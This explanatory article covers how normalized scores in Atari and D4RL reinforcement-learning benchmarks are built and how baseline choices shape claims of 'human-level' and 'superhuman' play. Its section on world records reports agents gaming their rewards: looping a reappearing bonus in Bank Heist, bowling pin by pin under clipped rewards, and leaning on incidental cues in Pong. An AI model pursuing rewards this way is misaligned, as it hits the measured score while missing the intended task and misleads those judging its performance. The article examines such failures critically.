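# Random, human and expert baselines in reinforcement learning benchmarks, and what they do to claims of progress

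## What is a normalized score, and why do reinforcement learning benchmarks use one?

In reinforcement learning, a normalized score measures a program's performance on a task against two fixed reference scores. A score of 0 matches a weak player, nearly always one that acts at random, and 100 matches a stronger player, such as a human or a trained program. Researchers use normalized scores because they test their methods on dozens of tasks with different scoring systems. Claims of "human-level" play across a collection of video games are usually based on these scores.

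### Agents, returns and training runs

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions. The program is the *agent*, and what it acts on, such as a video game or a simulated robot, is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

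An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish, such as a single game. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, which in Atari games is usually the final score. Luck affects each episode, so researchers run many and report the average return.

Luck also affects training. A *run* is one complete training of an algorithm on a task, starting from scratch. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same game can produce agents of quite different strength, because the network starts from different random values, the agent tries different things while it learns, and even the arithmetic on graphics chips can vary slightly. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, therefore treat the score from a run as a random quantity, and a typical paper has only three to ten samples of it per task.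 Researchers often call runs that differ only in their random conditions "seeds", after the number that starts a random number generator.

Most of the famous results come from *online* reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly acts and uses the results to improve its policy. This is impractical where trial and error is too expensive or puts people at risk, as in health care or driving. In *offline* reinforcement learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm learns only from a fixed dataset collected beforehand, and the policy is used in the environment only after training has finished.

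### The test suites

The Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) is software that turned the games of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into a standard test. It runs the games on an emulator. The agent receives the screen image at 60 frames per second and can choose any of the 18 actions that the joystick and its one button allow. Its reward is normally the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. An episode ends when the game ends or a time limit runs out. Without a limit, an agent could make a game of Tennis last forever by never serving. The designers wanted tasks that no AI researcher had invented. Because the games were made for people, human scores are an obvious point of comparison. Researchers later settled on a standard list of 57 games.

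Atari 100k is a version of the same test with far less practice. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) observed that people pick up these games in minutes, while good algorithms needed the equivalent of weeks. They allowed the agent 100,000 actions per game. Each action lasts four frames, which makes 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play, compared with the usual 200 million frames, or about 39 days, on the full suite. They chose the 26 games in Atari 100k because their own method or an established rival did better than chance on them within the budget. This mostly excluded games on which every method would have had a normalized score near zero.

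*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known suite for offline learning. For each task, it supplies a fixed dataset, typically a million steps long, and a simulator for testing the finished policy. The simulator is needed because logged data is a poor guide to how well a new policy will perform, since the policy may take actions that aren't in the data. The tasks include steering through mazes, making simulated bodies run, controlling a robot hand, handling kitchen objects and driving in traffic. Several tasks share a simulator and differ only in whether the data came from a human demonstrator, a hand-written controller or a partly trained agent.

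### Why nobody averages the raw scores

A researcher with scores from 26 or 57 games wants to summarize them in one number. A plain average is useless because the games score on different scales. In Pong, a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins, so the return always lies between −21 and 21. In Atlantis, Bellemare and colleagues recorded an average of 33,058 points for an agent that pressed buttons at random.

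An average of raw scores depends mostly on the few games with the largest scores. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and practises inside it, on all 26 games of Atari 100k. Its average raw score is about 5,384. Crazy Climber, at 47,130 points, accounts for a third of that, and five games account for more than three quarters. A ranking based on this average would give researchers little reason to work on Pong. Improving the agent's Pong return from −5.5 to a perfect score would raise the average by 1, while a one per cent improvement in Crazy Climber would raise it by 18.

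Raw scores in D4RL also differ widely in scale between tasks. In its AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, while in HalfCheetah, where a simulated body runs, a good policy scores more than 12,000.

### The formula

The remedy is to measure each score against two others from the same task. The *lower reference* is the score that becomes 0, and the *upper reference* is the score that becomes 100:

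**normalized score = 100 × (agent's score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)**

The denominator is called the *reference range*. Some papers leave out the factor of 100 and use a scale from 0 to 1.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Random play scores 1.7 on average and the human reference is 30.5, so the reference range is 28.8. An agent that scores 100 beats random play by 98.3 points. Dividing 98.3 by 28.8 gives 3.41, so the agent's normalized score is 341%.

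That figure means that the agent's gain over random play was 3.41 times the human's gain over random play. It does not mean that the agent scored 3.41 times as many points or was 3.41 times as skilful. In Breakout, the ratio of points is close to the normalized score because random play earns almost nothing. Random play in Crazy Climber already earns 10,780 points, so DreamerV3's 47,130 points are 1.3 times the human score but give a normalized score of 145%.

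A *human-normalized score* sets random play at 0 and a human tester at 100. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, used this scale to present the results of DQN, the DeepMind agent that made Atari famous as a test, on 49 games. Fu and colleagues adopted the same formula for D4RL, but with a different upper reference for each domain, which they call the expert. This gives an *expert-normalized score*. In both suites the reference scores are constants. Lu and colleagues, writing in July 2026, took their human and random scores from earlier work, as Atari papers usually do.

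Here is what the formula does to six of DreamerV3's 26 scores. Each comes from a single run, averaged over 20 episodes.

| Game | Random play | Human | Reference range | DreamerV3 | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 82.7 | 688% |
| Crazy Climber | 10,780.5 | 35,829.4 | 25,048.9 | 47,130.0 | 145% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 35.3 | −5.5 | 43% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 8.6 | 24% |
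| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 41,986.3 | 412.0 | 0.8% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 69,546.4 | 100.0 | 0.1% |

After normalization, Crazy Climber no longer dominates the other games, and the negative Pong score, which would have looked like failure, lies almost halfway between random play and the human score. The Pong result depends on subtracting the random score first. Dividing by the human score alone would have given −38%.

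An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative score, and scores can also exceed 100%, by an amount that depends on the game. In Pong, the most an agent can get is 118%, for a perfect 21. Simulus, another agent that Lu and colleagues trained, came within a fraction of a point of perfect Pong, for 118%, and scored 161.5 in Breakout, for 555%. The difference between those percentages is little evidence of which game Simulus plays better.

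Normalizing doesn't change how agents rank within a game, because the formula scales and shifts every agent's score in the same way. Across games, it determines how much each raw point counts. One extra point in a game is worth 100 divided by the reference range, in percentage points. On the standard list of 57 games, that range runs from about 2 points in Double Dunk, a basketball game, to about 69,500 in Private Eye, according to the table in *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022). One more point therefore adds 47 percentage points to the normalized score in Double Dunk, but only about a thousandth of a percentage point in Private Eye. An average of normalized scores is still a weighted sum of raw scores, with weights determined by the reference players' scores.

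### What a headline number leaves out

A sentence such as "the method reaches 81% of human performance on Atari 100k" conceals three decisions.

A normalized score depends partly on which player's score is set to 0. Even the score for random play varies between papers. Bellemare and colleagues report 33,058 for random play in Atlantis, while Aitchison and colleagues report 12,850. For Crazy Climber, the two figures are 2,335 and 10,780. Differences in how often the random player picks a new action and how long an episode may last probably explain much of this variation.

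The player whose score is set to 100 may be a human tester, a world-record holder, or a program that somebody trained or wrote by hand, and these can be very different players. Bellemare and colleagues, who tried several ways of normalizing, were already wary of human references. They pointed out that people often play without trying to maximize the score and have knowledge of the world that an agent lacks.

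The last decision is how to combine the scores from different tasks. The 81% in the sentence above is the mean of DreamerV3's 26 normalized scores in Lu and colleagues' results. The median, or middle score, is 38%. Both are correct, but the mean is much higher because the games Boxing and Krull together contribute more than half of the total, while the agent falls short of the human reference in 22 of the 26 games. Normalizing therefore reduces differences in scale between games but doesn't remove them. Aitchison and colleagues found that normalized scores still differed "by many orders of magnitude" between games, and took logarithms before doing anything further. The median is the most common summary on the full suite, and papers on Atari 100k, such as *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), commonly give both the mean and the median.

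The following sections examine these three decisions. They then cover variation between training runs and differences in tuning and test conditions, both of which also affect any comparison between methods.

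## Who is the human in human-normalized Atari scores?

When DeepMind introduced human-normalized scores with DQN, the human was one professional games tester, whom the paper does not name. Later papers, including current work on Atari 100k, often use a different set of human scores, and it is much less clear who produced them.

### The tester and the random player

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), compared DQN with the tester on 49 games. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The average score from those episodes became the upper reference. Across all 49 games, the tester had about 100 hours of practice and up to about 80 hours of scored play.

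The researchers tried to give the tester and DQN the same conditions. Both used the same emulator, running at the console's normal 60 frames per second. The tester could not pause, save or reload a game, and played without sound because DQN received only images. DQN played 30 episodes of each game under the same five-minute limit. To vary the starting position, it began each episode by doing nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30. Researchers call these *no-op starts*, after "no operation".

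The human player practiced each game for two hours, while DQN trained on each for the equivalent of about 38 days. The comparison therefore shows how well each played after training, not how quickly they learned. Two hours of practice is also too little to reach world-record scores.

The lower reference score came from a program that chose a random action ten times a second and held each one for six frames. Mnih and colleagues picked this rate because it is about as fast as a person can press the fire button, and because a faster random player produced misleading scores in a handful of games. The rate can matter because a player that picks a new direction on every frame mostly jitters in place, while one that holds each direction for a tenth of a second travels farther.

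They also tested a random player that acted on every frame. In 43 of the 49 games, this changed DQN's normalized score by 5% or less. The exceptions were Krull, Robotank, Boxing, Breakout, Demon Attack and Crazy Climber. DQN was far ahead of the tester in all six, so the random player's action rate did not affect whether DQN counted as human-level in those games.

### Why 75% counted as human level

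The "human-level" claim in the paper's title depends on a threshold. Mnih and colleagues treated DQN as comparable to the tester wherever its normalized score was 75% or more, as it was in 29 of the 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis announced that DQN had reached more than 75% of the level of "a professional human player" in more than half the games.

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reprinted the scores for each game. DQN equalled or beat the tester in 23 games and had human-normalized scores between 76% and 98% in six more. A threshold of 100% would have changed "more than half the games" to slightly less than half. In the other 20 games, DQN's normalized scores ranged from 70% in Asterix to zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where it never scored a point.

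Other DeepMind papers kept the threshold. Nair and colleagues used it for Gorila, a version of DQN that trains on many machines at once. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reported "human level performance on 42 out of 57 games" for an agent with a redesigned network. It did not state a threshold, but its scores give 42 games only if 75% counts as human level.

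| Agent | Games tested | 75% or more | 100% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 49 | 29 | 23 |
| Gorila | 49 | 25 | 19 |
| Dueling network | 57 | 42 | 37 |

The wording also became stronger. In their introduction, Nair and colleagues wrote that Gorila "outperformed human professional on 25 games", but it did so on only 19. On the other six, it came within 25% of the professional's score.

### Human starts

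The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same game. An agent could therefore score well by memorizing a sequence of button presses, and a few idle steps at the start of each game offer only limited protection against this.

Nair and colleagues proposed a harder test called *human starts*. For each game, the agent started from 100 positions picked at random from a professional's recorded play. An episode lasted until the game ended or reached 30 minutes, including the part the human had already played. Only points the agent won itself counted. The random player started from the same positions, so both reference scores changed. In Pong, for example, random play scored −18.0 instead of −20.7, and the human reference was 15.5.

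DQN did much worse on this test. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give its median normalized score over the 49 games as 93.5% with no-op starts and 47.5% with human starts. It scored less than the random player in seven games, including Asterix, where it had reached 70% with no-op starts. This is good evidence that DQN had trouble with positions it would not have reached on its own. However, the time limit and the reference scores changed along with the starting positions, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memorization.

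Percentages from the two tests are not comparable. *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several improvements to DQN in one agent, reports results from the two kinds of start in separate tables.

### Two tables of human scores

Even for no-op starts, there are two tables of human scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues printed the first, and said its random and human scores were the ones Mnih and colleagues had used. It lists human scores of 9.3 in Pong, 6,875.4 in Alien and 4.3 in Boxing. Nair and colleagues printed the same numbers.

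The second table was in use by November 2015, when it appeared in a paper by Wang and colleagues. Its human scores are 14.6 in Pong, 7,127.7 in Alien and 12.1 in Boxing. The random scores are unchanged. Wang and colleagues wrote that they followed the setup of van Hasselt and colleagues closely, but they did not explain the new human scores.

Of the 49 games that appear in both tables, 16 have the same human score, apart from rounding. The score is higher in the second table in 23 games and lower in ten. Some of the differences are large:

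| Game | Human, first table | Human, second table | Human, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 309.6 | 860.5 | 740.2 |
| Seaquest | 20,181.8 | 42,054.7 | 40,425.8 |
| Asteroids | 13,156.7 | 47,388.7 | 36,517.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693.4 | 6,951.6 | 15,375.0 |
| Fishing Derby | 5.5 | −38.7 | 5.1 |
| Private Eye | 69,571.3 | 69,571.3 | 64,169.1 |

Longer episodes would explain some of the increases. In Enduro, Seaquest and Asteroids, the scores in the second table are much closer to the human-starts scores, which came from up to 30 minutes of play, than to the original five-minute scores. But more time can't explain why the human score in Ms. Pac-Man fell by more than half, or why the human went from narrowly winning Fishing Derby to losing heavily. Those changes suggest that the second table's scores came from new sessions, and perhaps from a new player.

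Aitchison and colleagues took the second table from the paper on Agent57, a later DeepMind agent, and labelled its column "Av. Human", for average human. They warned that these scores differ from the professional scores of Mnih and colleagues. Most likely, somebody collected new human scores for many of the games and kept the old ones for the rest. If so, the human scores in the second table do not all come from one person tested under one set of rules.

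The difference changes normalized scores. A perfect 21 in Pong is 41.7 points above random play. The gap between the human and random scores is 30.0 points in the first table and 35.3 in the second, so the same perfect score is normalized to 139% with the first table and 118% with the second.

Normalizing DQN's original game scores with the second table lowers its median over the 49 games from 93.5% to 79.3%, and the number of games at 75% or more from 29 to 26. DQN drops below 75% in Beam Rider, Enduro, H.E.R.O. and Up and Down, and rises above it in Chopper Command. This calculation may be unfair to DQN if the second human had more than the five minutes per episode that DQN had.

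The mean is more sensitive, because a single game can change it a lot. DreamerV3, which Lu and colleagues retrained on Atari 100k, scored 82.7 points in Boxing. That is a human-normalized score of 688% with the second table, which they used, but it would be 1,967% with the first. Using the first table for Boxing alone would raise the agent's mean over 26 games from 81% to about 130%.

### What one point is worth

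Boxing has this effect because its reference range is tiny, so each point counts for a lot. The two tables compare as follows:

| Game | Range, first table | One point adds | Range, second table | One point adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 3.1 | 32 percentage points | 2.15 | 47 percentage points |
| Boxing | 4.2 | 24 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| Pong | 30.0 | 3.3 | 35.3 | 2.8 |
| Breakout | 30.1 | 3.3 | 28.8 | 3.5 |
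| Private Eye | 69,546.4 | 0.0014 | 69,546.4 | 0.0014 |

With the baselines in the first table, one more point in Boxing raises an agent's human-normalized score as much as about 16,600 more points in Private Eye.

A small range usually means that the human was not much better than random play. In the basketball game Double Dunk, where a negative score means that the opponent finished ahead, random play averages −18.6 and the original tester averaged −15.5. Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' improved version of DQN, raised the score from −18.1 to −6.3. The normalized score rose from 17% to 397%, almost four times the human level, but the agent still lost on average, as the human had.

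In the first table, the human scored 17,297.6 on Video Pinball, only 6% more than random play's 16,256.9. DQN scored 42,684, about two and a half times the human's score, which gives it a normalized score of 2,539%. With human starts, the human scored less than the random player, 15,641 against 20,452. The human score minus the random score is then negative, so the formula gives better agents lower normalized scores. Gorila's 112,093 points should have been normalized to −1,905%, but Nair and colleagues list the result as a positive number. They left the game out of their main chart.

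Wang and colleagues list a random score of 16,256.9 for Video Pinball, but their percentages for the game can be reproduced only with a random score of zero. They report 1,114% for DQN in this game and a mean of 228% over 57 games. Using the listed random score would raise these figures to 12,793% and 433%. Aitchison and colleagues also list zero for random play in Video Pinball, so the substitution appears to have carried over into their table.

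Wang and colleagues knew that small ranges were a problem. They warned that a tiny difference between two agents can become "hundreds of percent" on the human scale. For comparing a new agent with an older one, they used a different formula:

**improvement = (new agent − old agent) / (the higher of human and old agent − random play)**

When the older agent outscores the human, its score replaces the human's in the denominator. In Boxing, the dueling network scored 99.4 and Double DQN 91.6. That gap is 65 percentage points on the human-normalized scale, but only 8.5% with this formula. The formula also keeps a rise from 1% to 2% of human performance from looking like a doubling of skill. But the result depends on which older agent the researchers choose, so it can't serve as a common scale across many papers.

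### The case for keeping the baseline

The tester was a reasonable choice for the original purpose. Mnih and colleagues wanted to show that one algorithm with one set of hyperparameters could learn many different games from the screen and the score. They needed an outside standard for its scores, and earlier programs were a weak one, since DQN beat the best of them in 43 of the 49 games. A practised person playing under the same time limit, without sound or saved games, was more informative. They were asking whether DQN was roughly as good as a competent player across the set, and an error of a few points in Pong would hardly have affected the answer.

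A fixed reference also makes it easier to compare new agents with published results. Aitchison and colleagues estimated that a single run of Rainbow on all 57 games takes 13,680 hours on a graphics processor. Few groups have the resources to retrain every rival agent, let alone hire a human tester, so they copy published scores. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the A3C agent, compares its results for human starts with scores for DQN, Double DQN and the dueling network taken from three earlier papers. Copying raw scores doesn't require a human reference, but a summary over all the games needs a common scale, and replacing the human scores would mean recalculating every earlier summary.

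Some comparisons between agents remain useful even when the human score is poor. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN with DQN's hyperparameters, tested it the same way and used the same reference scores. Its median normalized score was 114.7%, compared with 93.5% for DQN. A stronger human tester would have lowered both figures without changing which agent did better in any single game, although the human scores can affect how the agents rank across games.

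These advantages depend on everyone using the same numbers. Two papers that both report a "human-normalized score" may have used different human scores, different kinds of start or, in Video Pinball, different scores for random play, and readers can't tell which from the percentages alone.

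## What does a "superhuman" Atari score establish?

Papers that use the same human scores can still mean different things by "superhuman". The word may mean that an agent's mean or median human-normalized score is above 100%, that it beats the human tester in every game, or that it beats the world records. A stricter standard would also limit the agent to the amount of practice a person gets. In 2020 an agent beat the tester in all 57 games, but it had practised for the equivalent of decades and had not beaten many of the world records.

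### Mean, median and every game

An agent can get a high mean from a few enormous scores. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, collected the published results of a dozen leading agents. Among those that learn without a model of the game, GDI-H3, which Fan helped to develop, has the highest mean, 9,621%. In James Bond, random play scores 29 points and the human tester 302.8, so GDI-H3's 620,780 points become 226,717%. That game accounts for 41% of the agent's mean. GDI-H3 scored below the tester in seven other games, including Private Eye (22%) and Pitfall (3%).

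The median avoids this problem, but an agent with a high median can still fail badly in some games. Never Give Up, a DeepMind agent designed to keep exploring, had a median of 1,208%. It scored 2% in Surround and −46% in Skiing, which is worse than random play.

DeepMind built Agent57 on top of Never Give Up and named it after the 57 games. The researchers limited each game's normalized score to between 0 and 100% before averaging, so an agent could average 100% only if it at least matched the human score in every game, which Agent57 did. Its narrowest win was in Skiing, where it scored −4,202.6 and the human −4,336.9, for a normalized score of 101%.

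GDI-H3's mean is about twice Agent57's 4,764%, but only Agent57 beat the human tester in all 57 games. Agent57's result is therefore better evidence that one method can cope with the whole set. The mean mostly reflects how high an agent scores in games it has already mastered.

### Comparing agents with world records

Some people play Atari games much better than the tester, so Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) compared agents with human world records in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* They found records for 58 of 61 games on Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video game records.

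On the usual human-normalized scale, the world records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. The researchers put Rainbow, then one of the strongest agents, at a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

The mean is a poor measure of this gap because it depends heavily on Video Pinball. In the scores that Toromanoff and colleagues list, the human beat random play by only 1,947 points in that game, while the record is over 89 million, so the record's normalized score is about 4.6 million per cent. Across the 54 games that have a random score, a human score and a record, Video Pinball accounts for 85% of the total normalized score. Without it, the mean falls to about 14,800%. The median hardly changes, so it is much better evidence that record holders are far ahead of the tester.

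Toromanoff and colleagues then replaced the human score in the normalization formula with the world record, which gives a *record-normalized score*. On this scale, Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%, and Rainbow beat the record in two games. The tester's listed scores have a lower median, about 2.3%. Rainbow can therefore outscore a practised human in a typical game and still be far from the best human play.

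The researchers also looked at why the agents fell so far short. Some causes lay in how the agents learned:

- **Clipped rewards.** During training, Rainbow-style agents treat any reward above 1 as if it were 1. In Bowling, this removes the incentive to bowl strikes, and the agent learns to knock down pins one at a time.
- **Too little exploration.** In Kangaroo, the agent finds easy points on the first level and never tries to reach the next.
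- **Missing background knowledge.** In River Raid, a player can shoot a fuel container for immediate points or collect the fuel and fly for longer. The agents shoot it and soon run out.
- **Repetitive loops.** In Bank Heist, the agent discovered that a bonus reappears when it changes level, and collected the same bonus until time ran out.

An agent can beat the tester while playing in any of these ways. A high human-normalized score is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned to play the game as its designers intended.

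### Stricter rules

Toromanoff and colleagues also retrained Rainbow under rules that Marlos Machado and colleagues had proposed in 2018. The main changes were:

- **Sticky actions.** At each step there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This makes memorized sequences of button presses much less useful.
- **No life signal.** Many Atari games give the player several lives. The original Rainbow ended a training episode whenever the agent lost one, which helped it learn to avoid dying. Under the stricter rules, an episode continues until the game is over.
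- **Full action set.** The agent must choose among all 18 actions. Earlier agents could choose only from the actions that have an effect in the game at hand.

The researchers also averaged scores over 100 consecutive training episodes, whereas Rainbow's published scores came from the best version of the agent found during training.

| Rainbow's results | Time limit | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
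|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 30 minutes | 4.20% | 24.10% | 2 |
| Stricter rules | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Stricter rules | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Stricter rules | None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

With the same 30-minute limit, a change of rules lowered Rainbow's median by 1.59 percentage points. That is almost as large as Rainbow's lead over DQN under matched conditions, which was about 1.8 points.

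The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes. The researchers also used their own version of Rainbow's code and could do only one training run for most games. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though. When they trained Rainbow five times on 14 of the games, the median varied by only about 0.2 points.

### How long should a game last?

Some papers stop a game after five minutes and others after 30. In games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so it can score roughly six times as much in 30 minutes as in five without playing any better.

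A time limit also makes strong agents harder to compare. If they all survive until the end, they get nearly the same score, and we can learn little about the algorithms from the remaining differences. Toromanoff and colleagues saw this pattern in published scores for Atlantis and Video Pinball.

Mistakes about the limit can also go unnoticed. The paper that introduced PPO reports 2,311,815 points in Atlantis. Toromanoff and colleagues thought this was almost certainly an error because so high a score seemed impossible in 30 minutes. Fan lists 3,837,300 points for GDI-H3, also with a 30-minute limit. If Toromanoff and colleagues were right, GDI-H3 probably had more than 30 minutes.

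Toromanoff and colleagues named their full set of proposed rules SABER, short for Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning. It removes the time limit, apart from a practical maximum of 100 hours, but ends an episode if the agent goes five minutes without a reward. The researchers added the five-minute rule because the emulator sometimes froze. In Battle Zone, even 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game.

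With no limit on playing time, Rainbow was still scoring in Atlantis and Defender after 100 hours, so the researchers treated its scores there as infinite. A single infinite score would make the mean infinite, so they counted each one as 200% of the record when calculating the mean.

The 200% cap is arbitrary, and it affects comparisons. The researchers built an improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, which also learned to play Asteroids indefinitely. Rainbow had scored less than 1% in that game. Rainbow-IQN's mean was 6.4 points higher than Rainbow's, and Asteroids accounts for about 3.4 of those points. A higher cap would have made the improvement look larger. The median, which the cap did not affect, rose only from 2.83% to 3.13%.

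### Are world records a fair standard?

Later agents did much better against the records. Fan filled in the missing records and calculated a mean record-normalized score of 126% for Agent57 and 154% for GDI-H3. Even so, at least 35 of the 57 records still stood. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) charts Atari progress on both the human-normalized scale and SABER's record-based scale, so the newer measure has not replaced the older one.

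A mean above 100% hides very uneven results. The last column of the table below combines Fan's listed scores for Agent57 with the random scores and records from Toromanoff and colleagues.

| Game | Human tester | Agent57 | World record | Agent57, human-normalized | Agent57, record-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.7 | 21 | 117% | 99% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 79,716 | 101,800 | 115% | 78% |
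| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 63,994 | 290,090 | 959% | 22% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 9,352 | 1,219,200 | 197% | 0.8% |
| Video Pinball | 17,668 | 992,341 | 89,218,328 | 5,617% | 1.1% |
| Star Gunner | 10,250 | 839,574 | 77,400 | 8,751% | 1,093% |

Star Gunner, Up and Down, and Time Pilot together contribute about 44 percentage points to Agent57's mean of 126%. The mean therefore has the same weakness on the record scale as on the human scale, which is that a few very high scores can make up for many low ones.

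Breaking a record means more in some games than in others, because some games have probably attracted far more serious competition. The Star Gunner record is only about eight times the tester's score, and Rainbow had already passed it with 127,029 points. The Video Pinball record is about 5,000 times the tester's score.

Differences in playing time also make the comparison unfair. Toromanoff and colleagues note that people set high scores over several hours. Fan lists a 30-minute limit for all the agents in the review, so an agent may fall short partly because it ran out of time. Fan defends the limit, arguing that a good agent should score quickly and that agents in some games, such as Kangaroo, would otherwise go in circles forever.

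In at least three games (Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender), a fault in the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches one million. Never Give Up, GDI-H3 and Agent57 all scored between 965,000 and 993,000 in Video Pinball. This fault, rather than a lack of skill, probably kept them near 1% of the record. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend ignoring the false penalty, but it may still affect published scores.

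Toromanoff and colleagues also found no record score for Double Dunk, Elevator Action or Tennis. They had to estimate the records for Boxing, Enduro, Pong and Skiing because the website recorded something else, such as the distance travelled. The record holders played outside the Arcade Learning Environment, presumably with controls that always carried out their inputs, whereas SABER's sticky actions sometimes repeat an agent's previous action instead of the one it chose.

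These problems make a single record-normalized average hard to interpret, but the records are still useful for individual games. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a person has scored 130 times as much as Agent57, so Agent57's human-normalized score of 197% does not show mastery.

### How much practice did the agent have?

Fan estimates that Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, equal to 52.7 years of continuous play. That is more than 200,000 times the tester's two hours of practice per game.

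Fan argues that a superhuman agent should beat people in learning speed as well as final score, and proposes a limit of 200 million training frames. That is still over 400 times as much play as the tester had for practice.

Atari 100k limits agents to just under two hours of play per game, which makes their practice time much closer to that of humans. Under this limit, DreamerV3 fell short of the human score in most games.

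Even when a human and an agent get the same amount of practice, the human starts with more knowledge. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that Atari's designers relied on what players already knew, such as that ladders are for climbing and skulls should be avoided. An agent that begins with a random network has to discover these things by trial and error. A low score on Atari 100k therefore reflects the agent's lack of background knowledge as well as how efficiently it learns.

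### What happens when the game gets easier?

Researchers normally train and test an Atari agent on exactly the same game, so a high score may depend on details that a human player would ignore. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making small changes to the games. Most of the changes should make a game easier or leave it about as hard.

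They built a tool called HackAtari, which changes a game by overwriting values in its memory as it runs. It can recolour objects, remove enemies or stop traffic. They took agents trained only on the original games and tested them on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents included DQN and three of its descendants, along with PPO and IMPALA, a DeepMind system that trains on many copies of a game at once.

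They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. The paper reports 134 participants in its main analysis, but in its description of the data it reports that 160 people finished and the researchers kept 128. Either way, there were only about nine people per game.

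The table compares the participants with PPO:

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the player | 18 | −15 | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 | 4 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 35.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
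| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 | 0 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| Space Invaders: shields move by three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 238 | 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 997 | 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where their score above random play fell by about 37%, compared with about 98% for PPO.

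Even IMPALA, which handled the changes better than the other standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. It outscored the average participant in 12 of the original games but in only five of the changed versions. For PPO, the number fell from 12 to two.

Pong may show what went wrong. The computer opponent normally moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's position roughly indicates where the ball is. Members of the same group had earlier found that agents learned to rely on this cue. In the changed version, the opponent stops moving when the ball heads towards the agent, which removes the cue. The game is now easier for anyone who watches the ball, but PPO went from winning comfortably to losing heavily.

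The failures have more than one cause. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive simplified images showing only where the objects are. One of these scored 259 in the original Breakout and 256 when the paddle and ball were red. Many failures after a colour change therefore seem to come from how an agent processes the image. But the same agent scored zero in versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest without enemies, so simplifying the images did not prevent every failure.

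In those two games, the agents may have learned a narrower goal than the designers intended. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) found that standard agents focused on fighting threats in Kangaroo and shooting enemies in Seaquest. Such agents have learned little about how to earn points once the enemies are gone. Emunds and colleagues instead trained agents with separate rewards for skills such as climbing and collecting fruit, and report that these agents did better in simplified games.

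In the human study, participants always played the changed game last, so extra practice may have raised their scores, although tiredness may have lowered them. The researchers also chose variations on which most agents had already done badly and on which they expected people to do well. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how often agents would fail after a randomly chosen change. The results do show that an agent can far exceed the human reference and still fail at a version of the game that people find easier.

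An average can also hide failures on individual games. Blüml and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the normalized scores, which leaves out the worst and best results. By that measure, IMPALA stayed above 100% of the tester's level on the changed games, even though it scored nothing in Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo or Seaquest.

### How good was the tester compared with ordinary players?

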